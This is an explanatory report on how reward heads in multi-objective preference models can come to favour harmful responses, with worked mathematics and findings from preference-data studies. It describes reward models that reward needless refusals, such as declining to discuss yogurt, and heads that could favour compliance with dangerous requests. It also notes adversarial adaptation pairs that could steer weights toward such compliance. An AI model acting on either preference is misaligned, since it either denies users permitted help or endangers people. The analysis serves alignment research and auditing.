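# Harmful preferences captured by individual reward heads in multi-objective preference models

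## What reward heads are and why one could reward something harmful

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to shape a chatbot's behaviour after its initial training on text. In chess the rules decide who won, and a program can check the answers to some mathematics and programming tasks, but no such check exists for the tone of a condolence letter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with no reward function, so developers have to build one from human data.

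A multi-objective reward model returns several numbers instead of one, each from its own reward head. In some of these models, a person decided beforehand what each head should measure. In others, the heads are learned from the data without names, and one of them may reward something harmful.

### From a pair of answers to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two responses, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

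P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the margin. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any probability, which is why *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) treats a score of 0.8 as having no stable meaning from one prompt to the next. The scale of the scores also differs between models. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, typical margins were 4 to 10 for Skywork, a single-head model, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, which has 19 heads.

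A language model normally ends in a large matrix that turns its internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes how to make a reward model by replacing that matrix with a single column of numbers, called the reward head, w. The rest of the network is called the backbone. Its internal state at the last token is the embedding, φ(x,y), a list of a few thousand numbers that represents prompt x and response y. The score is the dot product r = w·φ(x,y), which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

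In a simple example, each embedding has only two numbers. Response A is (1.0, 0.5), response B is (0.2, 0.9), and the head is (2, −1). A scores 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. The margin is 2, which gives A an 88 per cent chance of being the preferred answer. Applying the head to the difference between the embeddings, (0.8, −0.4), gives the same margin. A head is therefore a direction in embedding space, and it gives a higher score to whichever response lies further along that direction.

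A second head, (0, 3), gives A 1.5 and B 2.7, a margin of −1.2, so it scores B higher. With head weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined margin is 1.04 and A wins. Swapping the weights makes the combined margin −0.24, so B wins even though neither head has changed. We also can't tell what the two heads are about from the numbers (2, −1) and (0, 3).

### Four ways to get several heads

The main reason to use more than one head is that people disagree. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, a single score can at best rate the two equally. More generally, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that when the pairs come from groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model keeps an error that no increase in the model's capacity removes, and the lower bound on its loss rises as the groups' preferences diverge. There are also practical reasons.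 *Pragma-VL* (2026), a project on models that handle both images and text, compared rewards built from separate helpfulness and harmlessness heads with a reward from one head. The model trained on the single-head reward gave templated refusals to both harmful and legitimate questions.

The most direct way to get several heads is to train each one to predict a chosen rating. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this for ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They gathered ratings on 19 objectives from eight datasets, including correctness, honesty, code readability and a true-or-false judgement of safety. They froze the backbone and fitted each head to one objective by ordinary regression. A router, a small network that takes only the prompt as input, sets 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. It is meant to put weight on the safety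 head when a prompt is likely to draw out a dangerous answer, and on the helpfulness heads when the prompt is a mathematics problem.

Each head's label is useful, but it records the question that the raters answered and may not cover everything the head responds to. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads because about 200 people in the United States rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another, under different instructions. Most of the 19 heads also correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score to bring that correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

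In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) built Decomposed Reward Models without ratings, using about 550,000 ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then ran principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which data varies most, and used every direction it returned as a head. The number of heads therefore equals the embedding's dimension, which is 2,048 for the language model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The heads need no training, and no one has to specify what each one should reward.

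Another approach requires knowing who made each choice. It borrows from recommender systems, which predict a person's taste in films from the tastes of people who like some of the same ones. The model learns a small set of base reward functions that all users share, and a set of weights for each user. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps those weights non-negative and makes them sum to one. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, it fitted weights for new users from fewer than four pairs each, on average. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system, PReF, whose weights can be any number, including negative ones. PReF estimates a new user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, and selects each question for how much uncertainty the answer would remove. Its base functions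 had no names until Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses that each function scored highest and lowest, and GPT-4 proposed labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

MiCRo, Shen and colleagues' system, forms its heads without ratings or user identities. It assumes that each choice comes from one of several hidden groups of annotators and gives each group a linear head on top of a frozen reward model. A router estimates from the prompt which groups' preferences apply. The first training stage fits the heads and router together on preference pairs, with a penalty that discourages the router from assigning everything to one head. The second stage keeps the heads fixed and trains the router on about 50 examples per attribute, with prompts that also state what the user wants.

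Decomposed Reward Models, LoRe, PReF and MiCRo all use unlabelled heads. Their developers chose the number of heads and the data, and the fitting procedure determined what each head rewards.

### What the combined score is used for

The most important use of reward heads is in training. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) gives the standard formula as R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, which multiplies each head's score by its weight and adds the results into one reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy, the language model that answers users, so that its responses earn a higher R. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), for instance, combined pairs of ArmoRM's objectives in this way and trained a small Llama model on the result. Whatever a head rewards can end up in the policy's parameters and remain there after the reward model is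 no longer used.

A system can also use reward heads just to select responses. The policy generates several, and the system keeps the one with the highest combined score. PReF steers GPT-4 this way in one experiment, and *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM's score to judge candidate rewrites of a text that contains private details. The policy does not change, so the worst a bad head can do is make the system keep the worst candidate.

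Unlabelled heads matter most when a system is fitted to a new person or task. Someone supplies an adaptation set, which is a few preference pairs of their own, and the system sets the head weights to match. Luo and colleagues used 5 pairs per attribute on one benchmark and 15 on another, which is little evidence for weighting 100 heads. If each head ranked responses at random, about three of the 100 would agree with all five pairs by chance.

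Their weighting rule also penalizes poor heads only mildly. Each head gets a weight proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss measures how poorly the head predicts the person's choices. A head that scores all responses alike has a loss of 0.69. A head with a loss of 1.0 does worse, yet it still receives about half the weight of a good head with a loss of 0.3. Because no weight reaches zero, a head that rewards something unwanted would still affect every fitted reward unless someone removed it by hand.

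### The warning

Luo and colleagues, who developed the method, warn in their ethics statement that it "does not inherently control the meaning of each reward head", so a head could unintentionally capture harmful human preferences. They call for thorough evaluation before deployment. They add that preference datasets carry the prejudices of the people and models that produced them, which could shape the principal components, and they recommend filtering and bias reduction before any large-scale use.

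They add in the limitations section that they did not examine the heads one by one because there were 2,048 or 4,096 of them. They did measure how accurately the top 100 predict choices on benchmark attributes such as safety and humour, which shows what those heads are good at but not what else they reward. They leave to future work whether the last 100 hold mostly noise or "meaningful subtleties".

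Shen and colleagues repeat the warning for MiCRo, writing that its heads form without explicit supervision and may encode beneficial or harmful preferences, including malicious intent. They propose checking each head against safety datasets and masking any that scores rejected responses unusually high. The two papers share four authors, so their warnings are not independent, and neither team reports finding a harmful head. Their methods do nothing to rule out such heads, which is a good reason to check for them, but the warnings are not evidence of how common harmful heads are.

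### Three different things that can look alike

In this report, a harmful preference is a consistent tendency to favour responses that injure, deceive or wrong someone over sound responses to the same prompt. A head captures that preference when its scores consistently rank responses in that order. Suppose an auditor finds a head that scores instructions for tracking an ex-partner's phone above a refusal to give them. That result could have at least three causes, which require different fixes.

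A reward head may reward something harmful because it has accurately learned what annotators preferred. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) presents a method for describing what a preference dataset contains, and distinguishes the preferences the dataset can measure from those its annotators actually express. For example, a dataset with no refusals can't be used to measure preferences about refusals. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbot answers, Movva and colleagues found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

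A head could also reward something harmful because the model learned the wrong lesson from innocent choices by annotators. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) documents a harmlessness reward model that gives a policy high reward for refusing to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, kept out of training, penalises the same refusals. The likely explanation is that refusing was usually right in the harmlessness data, so the model learned to reward refusal itself, though the experiment does not trace the cause. This was a dedicated reward model with a named objective, and the resulting behaviour is more useless than harmful, but the same mechanism could do real damage. If annotators picked confident answers because those were mostly correct, a head might come to reward confidence, and then rank an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose of a medicine above one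 that hesitantly gives the right dose.

The remaining possibility is that a harmless axis has the wrong sign. Principal component analysis finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is good, so Luo and colleagues note that both w and −w need consideration. In the numerical example, turning (2, −1) into (−2, 1) drops A's chance from 88 to 12 per cent. A reversal matters little for an axis that runs from formal to informal, but it matters a great deal for one that runs from cautious to reckless, because the reversed head would look exactly like a learned preference for recklessness. A negative weight has the same effect as a reversed head, and PReF allows negative weights. A novelist who rejects a few tame drafts of a crime scene could end up with a negative weight on a caution head, which would then apply to questions about medication too.

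An auditor cannot tell from the scores alone which of these histories a harmful head has, because flipping the sign of a linear head reverses all its rankings and so makes any harmful head look sound, whatever its origin. The auditor can learn more from the training pairs in which one response was harmful and the other sound, by counting which one the annotators chose. If they mostly chose the harmful response, the preference was theirs, and the remedy is to relabel or drop those pairs. If they mostly chose the sound one and the head still ranks the other way, the first thing to check is whether its sign is reversed. If such pairs are rare, or if harm always came with some other trait such as confidence, the preference probably came from how the model generalized. There is then nothing to relabel, and the dataset needs new pairs in which harm and the other trait don't occur together.

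## Mathematical analysis: why training does not fix what a head means

Relabelling bad pairs does little to fix the heads of a Decomposed Reward Model, though it is a reasonable repair for a head that learned from the labels. Principal component analysis makes almost no use of which response the annotator chose, so the heads that Luo and colleagues extract with it describe how responses differ. Whether one of these heads favours harm depends on the sign and weight it is given afterwards.

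### Heads that ignore the labels

For each pair of responses, Luo and colleagues compute the embedding difference z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected). The matrix zzᵀ has the entry zᵢzⱼ in row i and column j. Its average over all pairs, E[zzᵀ], measures how far responses differ along each axis and which differences occur together. The heads are the eigenvectors of this average matrix, the directions it stretches without turning. Each eigenvalue is the average squared margin that its head produces, so the first head is the direction along which paired responses differ most.

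If an annotator reverses her choice on one pair, the chosen and rejected responses swap places and z becomes −z. Because (−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ, the matrix and its eigenvectors do not change. Labeling all 550,000 pairs at random would therefore produce the same heads.

Suppose four pairs record how much longer the chosen response is, then how much further it complies with a harmful request, as (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). These annotators split on length and twice chose compliance. The average matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the heads are (1, 0), which measures length, and (0, 1), which measures compliance. If the annotators had chosen the refusal both times, the last two pairs would both be (0, −1) and the heads would be the same, so a dataset labelled entirely by careful people gives the same compliance axis as one labelled by malicious people.

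In practice the labels do have a small influence. Luo and colleagues ran the analysis with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, which first subtract the mean difference μ = E[z] from every z. The matrix is then E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ, and the labels affect it only through μ. For Gemma-2B, μ summarizes 550,000 choices in 2,048 averages. Reversing every label still leaves the matrix unchanged, since (−μ)(−μ)ᵀ = μμᵀ, but reversing only some of them can change it. The table lists each head in the example with its eigenvalue.

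| Choices | Heads without centring | Mean of z | Heads with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Length, 2; compliance, 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | Length, 2; compliance, 0.25 |
| One compliance label flipped | Length, 2; compliance, 0.5 | (0, 0) | Length, 2; compliance, 0.5 |
| The (2, 0) label flipped | Length, 2; compliance, 0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | (0.89, 0.45), 1.25; (−0.45, 0.89), 0 |

Flipping the length label rotates the axes, so that each head mixes length with compliance. The annotators now always prefer the shorter or the more compliant response, and the head (−0.45, 0.89) scores their preferred response higher in all four pairs, by the same margin each time. Because that margin is constant, its variance is zero, and the head that best matches the annotators ranks last. Centring does make the heads depend on the labels, but it tends to rank directions lower when people agree on them.

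Real data are evidently less extreme, because Luo and colleagues found that their first head had the highest overall accuracy. Their Gemma-2B backbone may explain this. It appears to be the model described in Ray2333's *Gemma 2B rewardmodel baseline*, a model card on Hugging Face. The developer trained that model with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same preference dataset. Such training should separate chosen from rejected responses along the trained head, which would make that direction a leading principal component. Label invariance therefore holds only while the embeddings stay fixed. Retraining the backbone on corrected labels would change the heads, though nobody could predict how.

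Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, Luo and colleagues take 50 eigenvectors and add the negative of each, which makes the 100 heads used in their adaptation experiments. If any of the 50 separates sound responses from harmful ones, which depends on the data, then either it or its negative rewards harm, even if no annotator preferred harmful responses. With the Gemma-2B backbone, the best single heads scored the correct response higher in 74.5 per cent of the safety pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The negative of such a head scores the wrong response higher in those same pairs. Some of those wrong responses are needless refusals, so the figure is not a rate of harm.

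### The argument for using principal components

Luo and colleagues support their choice of heads with a derivation that connects principal components to ordinary preference training. They write σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula and look for the head w that maximizes

J(w) = E[log σ(wᵀz)] − λ‖w‖², with λ > 0.

The first term is higher when the head agrees with the annotators, and the second keeps the head from growing without limit. At the maximum the gradient is zero:

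E[(1 − σ(wᵀz))z] − 2λw = 0.

For a small margin u, the analysis approximates 1 − σ(u) by ½ + cu, where c is described only as a constant. It also assumes that z averages to zero, which removes the ½ term. With Σ = E[zzᵀ], this leaves Σw = (2λ/c)w, the eigenvector equation for Σ.

The problem is that c is negative. The logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at zero, so 1 − σ has a slope of −¼, and the equation becomes Σw = −8λw. Σ has no negative eigenvalues, because each one is an average of squares, so the only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every response the same score.

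The argument would still fail with a more accurate approximation. J is strictly concave, and on centred data its exact gradient at w = 0 is ½E[z] = 0, so its only maximum is at w = 0. Centring makes every head's average margin zero, so the margins by which a head is right on some pairs are offset by those by which it is wrong on others. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes more than it rewards confident successes, so any nonzero weights lower J.

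In their first statement of the problem, Luo and colleagues fix the length of w at one, which rules out the zero head. But for small margins, the first term of J is then about −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8, which is largest where wᵀΣw is smallest. Training would therefore favour the last principal component over the first.

On data that have not been centred, the same approximation gives

w ≈ 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. Ordinary training starts from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses and plays down directions in which pairs vary a great deal. In the four-pair example with λ = 1/16, the trained head is (0, 1), compliance, while the first principal component is length. After one compliance label flips, μ is zero and the trained head vanishes, but the principal components without centring do not move. Preference training depends on exactly the quantity that centring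 subtracts.

Luo and colleagues say that the connection is approximate and does not make the two methods equivalent, and their method can stand without it. All 2,048 eigenvectors together form a basis, so some combination of them reproduces any linear head. The same is true of 2,048 random directions, unless they happen to be linearly dependent. The reason to prefer principal components is that they work better in experiments. On RPR, a benchmark of preferences such as humour and scientific rigour, a single trained head on Gemma-2B averaged 71.4 per cent. With five adaptation pairs per attribute, 100 random heads reached 84.8 per cent and the principal components reached 90.0. Weighted random heads therefore achieved nearly three-quarters of the principal components' improvement over the single head.

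The share was lower when an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B model supplied the embeddings. Random heads scored 63.0 per cent on RPR, below the single head's 74.6, while principal components scored 79.6. Weighting directions in which responses differ widely seems useful, but there is no mathematical reason to think that each direction corresponds to something a person wanted.

### Bases that can change without changing a prediction

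LoRe and PReF learn their heads from the labels and from knowing who made each choice, so the objection above does not apply to them, but their heads are not unique. If the basis heads are the columns of a matrix V and w is a user's head weights, the user's reward direction is Vw. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves every user's scores unchanged, because (VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) explains that, because the weights can take any sign, the data determine each user's reward and the space that the columns span, but not the individual columns.

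Suppose the columns are length, (1, 0), and compliance with harmful requests, (0, 1). A user with weights 1 and −0.5 likes long answers and dislikes such compliance, and her reward direction is (1, −0.5). If the compliance column becomes (1, 1) and her weights become 1.5 and −0.5, her reward direction stays the same. An auditor would find a compliance head in the first version and a head for long, compliant answers in the second, although both versions give every response the same reward. A suitable R can turn a column into any non-zero direction in the space, so a harmful-looking column may have only negative weights, and harmless-looking columns may combine into a harmful reward.

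Shenfeld and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity in PReF, where it let the weights or the base functions grow very large during training. They stabilized training by adding a penalty on the squared size of the users' weights. Rotating a list of weights does not change its squared size, so the penalty is the same for every rotated version of the basis. The names that GPT-4 gave to PReF's base functions therefore describe the particular basis that training produced, and GPT-4 could have given different names to an equally accurate basis.

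Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. They examine only the resulting reward directions, which no choice of R can alter, instead of interpreting columns. Signed weights can still reverse an entire reward. When the team fitted a single column to Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, 13 of 1,000 user fits had a negative total weight, so for those users the model reversed every decision it made for the rest of the population.

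In LoRe, Bose and colleagues prevent weights from reversing a column by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. If every column scores a sound response above a harmful one, every permitted mixture does too. Users with opposite preferences therefore need separate columns. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial users whom no single direction could satisfy. With one column, LoRe predicted 50.9 per cent of choices, about chance, while signed weights predicted 89.0 per cent. Adding a second column, which can point the opposite way from the first, raised LoRe to 88.8 per cent. A reversed preference in LoRe should therefore appear as a separate column, where an auditor can find it.

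Even so, the constraint leaves the columns some freedom. If the columns are length and compliance, and every user puts between 0.2 and 0.4 of the weight on compliance, the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) would fit all of them just as well. A user with weights 0.7 and 0.3 would then put a weight of 0.5 on each new column. The pure compliance column is more extreme than anything a user in the data wanted. It becomes dangerous when the weights fitted to a new user's few pairs happen to fall mostly on it.

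### Factors that occur together

Even when the basis and sign are fixed, the labels may not determine what a head rewards, because traits that always occur together in the training data can't be distinguished. Suppose the correct answer in every training pair is also the more confident one, and the two answers differ equally on both traits. The head's margin on each pair then depends only on the sum of its weights on correctness and confidence, so a head with weights 2 and −1 fits as well as one with −1 and 2. Given a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one, the first head scores the right answer 3 points higher, while the second scores the wrong answer 3 points higher.

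*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as a causal problem. Learning how much people care about a trait requires data containing every combination of that trait with the others, a condition the paper calls latent positivity. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated traits, and if the traits are strongly but not perfectly correlated, separating their effects is possible in principle but takes a great deal of data.

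They tested the weaker case on UltraFeedback, which is also a source of Luo and colleagues' training data. They made an artificial reward that was one-quarter truthfulness and three-quarters instruction-following, then trained single-score reward models on the resulting choices without showing them the two ratings. When the traits were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 69.3 per cent on new pairs similar to the training data and 64.5 per cent on pairs where the two traits favoured different responses. At a training correlation of 0.6, the figures were 67.8 and 59.7 per cent. An ordinary held-out test would barely reveal the problem, because accuracy on similar pairs fell by only 1.5 points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so training on it unmodified is roughly equivalent to the 0.6 case.

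Labelled heads have the same weakness, and a head's name is reliable only for prompts like the ones it was trained on. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset consists of requests for help judged on helpfulness and attempts to provoke bad behaviour judged on harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with artificial labels for the missing combinations, and trained one model with a separate head for each objective. When the objective and the kind of prompt matched perfectly in training, the model did well on matching pairs but scored just under 55 per cent on mismatched ones, such as a helpfulness judgement on a provocative prompt. Two other designs, one simpler and one more elaborate, did no better. Adding mismatched examples to the training data helped all three. Training the embedding not to reveal which objective the annotator had also helped, provided that some mismatched examples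 were present.

LoRe's released code contained an accidental case of perfect correlation. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, which put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response. Although the labels were genuine human choices, the heads learned only to detect this punctuation, and every column of the basis converged on that one direction. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98 per cent because those pairs had the same marks, and it fell to about 59 per cent after the correction.

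Principal components mix traits in another way. If length and compliance have equal variance, the heads are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.9, and each head weights the two traits equally. If the correlation is zero, any two perpendicular directions are equally valid. Unequal variances reduce the mixing, but perpendicular heads need not have separate meanings. An auditor who tested a blended head only on harmless requests would mistake it for a preference for long answers.

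Heads can also differ for reasons unrelated to people. Luo and colleagues borrowed their adaptation method, HyRe, from *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues train up to 100 heads on the same preference pairs and add the output of a fixed, random network to each one. The heads should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. On a RewardBench dataset of questions that a model should decline, weighting the heads equally gave 58.6 per cent accuracy, and weights chosen using the test answers gave 76.5 per cent. Random differences between the heads evidently lead them to handle dangerous questions quite differently, even though they had the same training.

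### How a few pairs choose the weights

HyRe and Decomposed Reward Models both weight their heads by exp(−loss), and the effect depends on whether the loss is averaged or summed over the pairs. Decomposed Reward Models, by Luo and colleagues, averages the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(margin). The weight is then proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the head gave to the person's choices. This mean approaches 1 for a perfect head and is ½ for a neutral head, which gives every choice a probability of one half, so no head can have more than twice the weight of a neutral one.

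With a summed loss, the probabilities multiply. After 15 pairs, a neutral head's product is (½)¹⁵, and a perfect head can have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times a neutral head's weight. With one perfect head, its reverse and 98 neutral heads, averaging gives the perfect head 2 per cent of the weight, and summing gives it 99.7 per cent.

HyRe itself sums mistakes instead of log losses. Each pair that a head gets wrong divides its weight by e, about 2.7. After 15 pairs, a head with no mistakes has about 1,100 times the weight of one with seven. Lee and colleagues chose to count mistakes because the log loss has no upper limit, so one badly misjudged pair can determine the weights. On the dataset of questions to decline, accuracy after ten examples was 71.3 per cent when counting mistakes and 62.3 per cent when using log loss. Luo and colleagues returned to the log loss but averaged it, which for 15 pairs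 means dividing the sum by 15. Lee and colleagues found that dividing their summed loss by 5 or more made the weights too even and lost some of the benefit.

A cap of two sounds like protection against a harmful head. It offers less than it seems to, because the 100 heads of Luo and colleagues come in opposite pairs. For any margin u, the loss of a head minus the loss of its reverse is exactly −u, so under the averaged formula

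weight of w / weight of −w = exp(average margin of w on the adaptation set).

An axis with an average margin of zero gets no net weight. Every other axis gets a net weight with the same sign as its average margin. A few pairs therefore determine which end of each of these axes counts as good, including axes that the person never thought about.

Suppose a user supplies five pairs from ordinary writing tasks. Each time she picks the longer answer, which also lies slightly further along the compliance axis, so every difference is (1, 0.2). With only these two axes and their reverses, the averaged formula gives length a net weight of 0.23 and compliance 0.05. If she later asks something dangerous and the candidate responses are equally long, the small weight on compliance is enough to rank the harmful answer first. HyRe's rule, which counts mistakes, makes the problem worse. Both heads match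 all five of her choices, so the rule would give each a net weight of 0.49, even though compliance differed only a fifth as much as length.

Small adaptation sets are unreliable for benign purposes too. Luo and colleagues repeated their RewardBench test with 20 draws of 15 pairs per category. Accuracy on safety had a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points on Gemma-2B and 3.6 on a reward model built from Llama 3 8B, even though the pairs in those draws were about safety. With only three pairs, performance was unstable and using fewer heads sometimes worked better. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted each new user's weights from five pairs, the results were 1.2 points worse than when they gave everyone the shared direction.

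Lee and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone could supply adversarial examples to steer a model towards harmful preferences. They suggest filtering adaptation data against known harmful content, and note that operators can log the examples and the resulting weights. Such a filter would stop a user who submits pairs that favour dangerous answers, but it would let through the five writing tasks, which contain nothing harmful. Operators would then have to check the logged weights to see that compliance had acquired a positive weight.

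## Studies of preference data: which harmful preferences are there to be learned

The worked examples used an invented compliance axis, but real preference datasets contain axes much like it, and in some of them people favour the compliant end.

### Turning a dataset into a list of preferences

Movva and colleagues wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. They convert each response into an embedding with a general-purpose OpenAI model and subtract one response's embedding from the other's, much as Luo and colleagues do. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each difference, a list of 1,536 numbers, from 32 features. Only about four features are active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recognisable contrast, such as emojis against no emojis, and the feature's sign shows which response has more of the trait.

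Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a phrase describing how the responses differ. GPT-5-mini then marks which response in each of 300 other pairs better fits that description. Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with only 4.9 of 32 when the team used principal components instead of an autoencoder. Luo and colleagues' heads are also principal components, although of a reward model's embeddings, so an auditor should expect many of them to be hard to describe briefly.

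The last step is a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature. It controls for the difference in word count, because people often prefer longer answers and the effect of length could otherwise be attributed to the feature. The result is a change in win rate, which is a response's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its chance when it has less. Since the order of the two responses is random, a change of −31 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 34.5 per cent of the time, other things being equal.

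These features achieve 93 per cent of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF. A list of harmless features from HH-RLHF would therefore be weak evidence that a reward model trained on that dataset had learned nothing harmful, because the list leaves out much of what the model learns.

### What people could choose and what they chose

The autoencoder and its descriptions identify the preferences a dataset can measure, without using labels. The regression on the annotators' choices shows which preferences the annotators expressed.

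The preferences that can be measured in a dataset depend heavily on how its responses were generated. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and many of the resulting features concern whether an answer engages with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model, instructed to express diverse values, wrote four answers to each prompt, so the features concern content, such as luxury or tradition. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues describe in Community Alignment is about refusing or fulfilling a harmful request, and its annotators had little opportunity to express a preference about that. The subtle differences between Community Alignment's responses can also be hard to describe. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which reimplemented the autoencoder to characterize the pairs that reward models memorize, found clear contrasts between groups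 of pairs in PRISM but few in Community Alignment.

The distinction between expressed and measurable preferences matters because unlabelled heads differ in which kind they use. LoRe, PReF and MiCRo learn from expressed preferences, whereas principal component analysis uses almost only measurable ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, a feature for fulfilling a harmful request is active in 27 per cent of pairs and lowers the win rate by 34 points. A head trained on those labels should penalize compliance with harmful requests, but Luo and colleagues' procedure could still use the same pairs to produce a head that rewards it.

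### Opposite lessons about refusal

The clearest evidence of a harmful expressed preference comes from LMArena. Movva and colleagues judge three of its five strongest features to be potentially unsafe. The strongest is the preference against refusals, and another is a preference against responses that avoid sexual content. They don't name the third, but cautious, noncommittal framing also lowers the win rate, by 21 points. The table gives the main findings about harmful requests and sexual content, with the share of pairs in which each feature is active.

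| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |

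Users reject some warranted refusals as well as needless ones. In the pairs where the refusal feature is strongest, one response correctly declines a toxic request, the other often produces unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly choose the second. Dislike of refusals does not fully explain the preference for sexual content. Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal (8.8 per cent of the dataset), and the effect did not change.

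Even so, the four example pairs they print all involve requests for fiction, most of it sexual or grotesque. Few of those stories would injure, deceive or wrong a real person. The greater danger is that a head could learn from them to score refusals low in general, and then score instructions for stalking someone above a refusal to give them. Movva and colleagues found that flipping the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs made a reward model much safer on a general test, which suggests that this does happen.

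HH-RLHF shows the opposite preference, perhaps because its annotators had different instructions and many of its prompts are deliberate provocations. The datasets also differ on preferences unrelated to safety. Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, Movva and colleagues compared the datasets by having GPT-5-mini mark the same 12 features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stresses harms helped responses on Reddit but hurt them in Community Alignment.

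Developers often train on several datasets. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways, though they did not test this. Refusals win about 35 per cent of the relevant pairs in LMArena and 57 per cent in HH-RLHF. If the refusal features in the two datasets measure roughly the same thing, refusals would win about 46 per cent in an equal mixture, and a single-head model trained on it could score refusal and compliance almost equally. A model like MiCRo could instead give each population its own head, and one of those heads would then favour compliance.

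### Preferences that come from irrelevance

The strongest preference about values in Community Alignment is against responses that emphasize sustainability. Their win rate is 34 points lower, a larger effect than that of refusals on LMArena. The annotators seem to have rejected these responses because they changed the subject. For example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to look for a host that runs on renewable energy. Hostility to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75 per cent of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

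A reward model could easily miss that distinction. If it learned to penalize any talk of the environment, it might score advice to pour old engine oil down a drain above advice to take it to a recycling centre, which nobody in the dataset would have wanted. Annotators also vary in how strongly they feel, and the average and spread that Movva and colleagues report imply that about one in ten favours the sustainable answer. A model with several heads might therefore represent sustainability separately, and a user who dislikes lectures about fashion could end up with a head that penalizes sustainability everywhere.

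HH-RLHF has a similar problem. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question have a win rate 14 points lower, the same penalty as for engaging with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, which would fit earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

### Methods that start from named features or written principles

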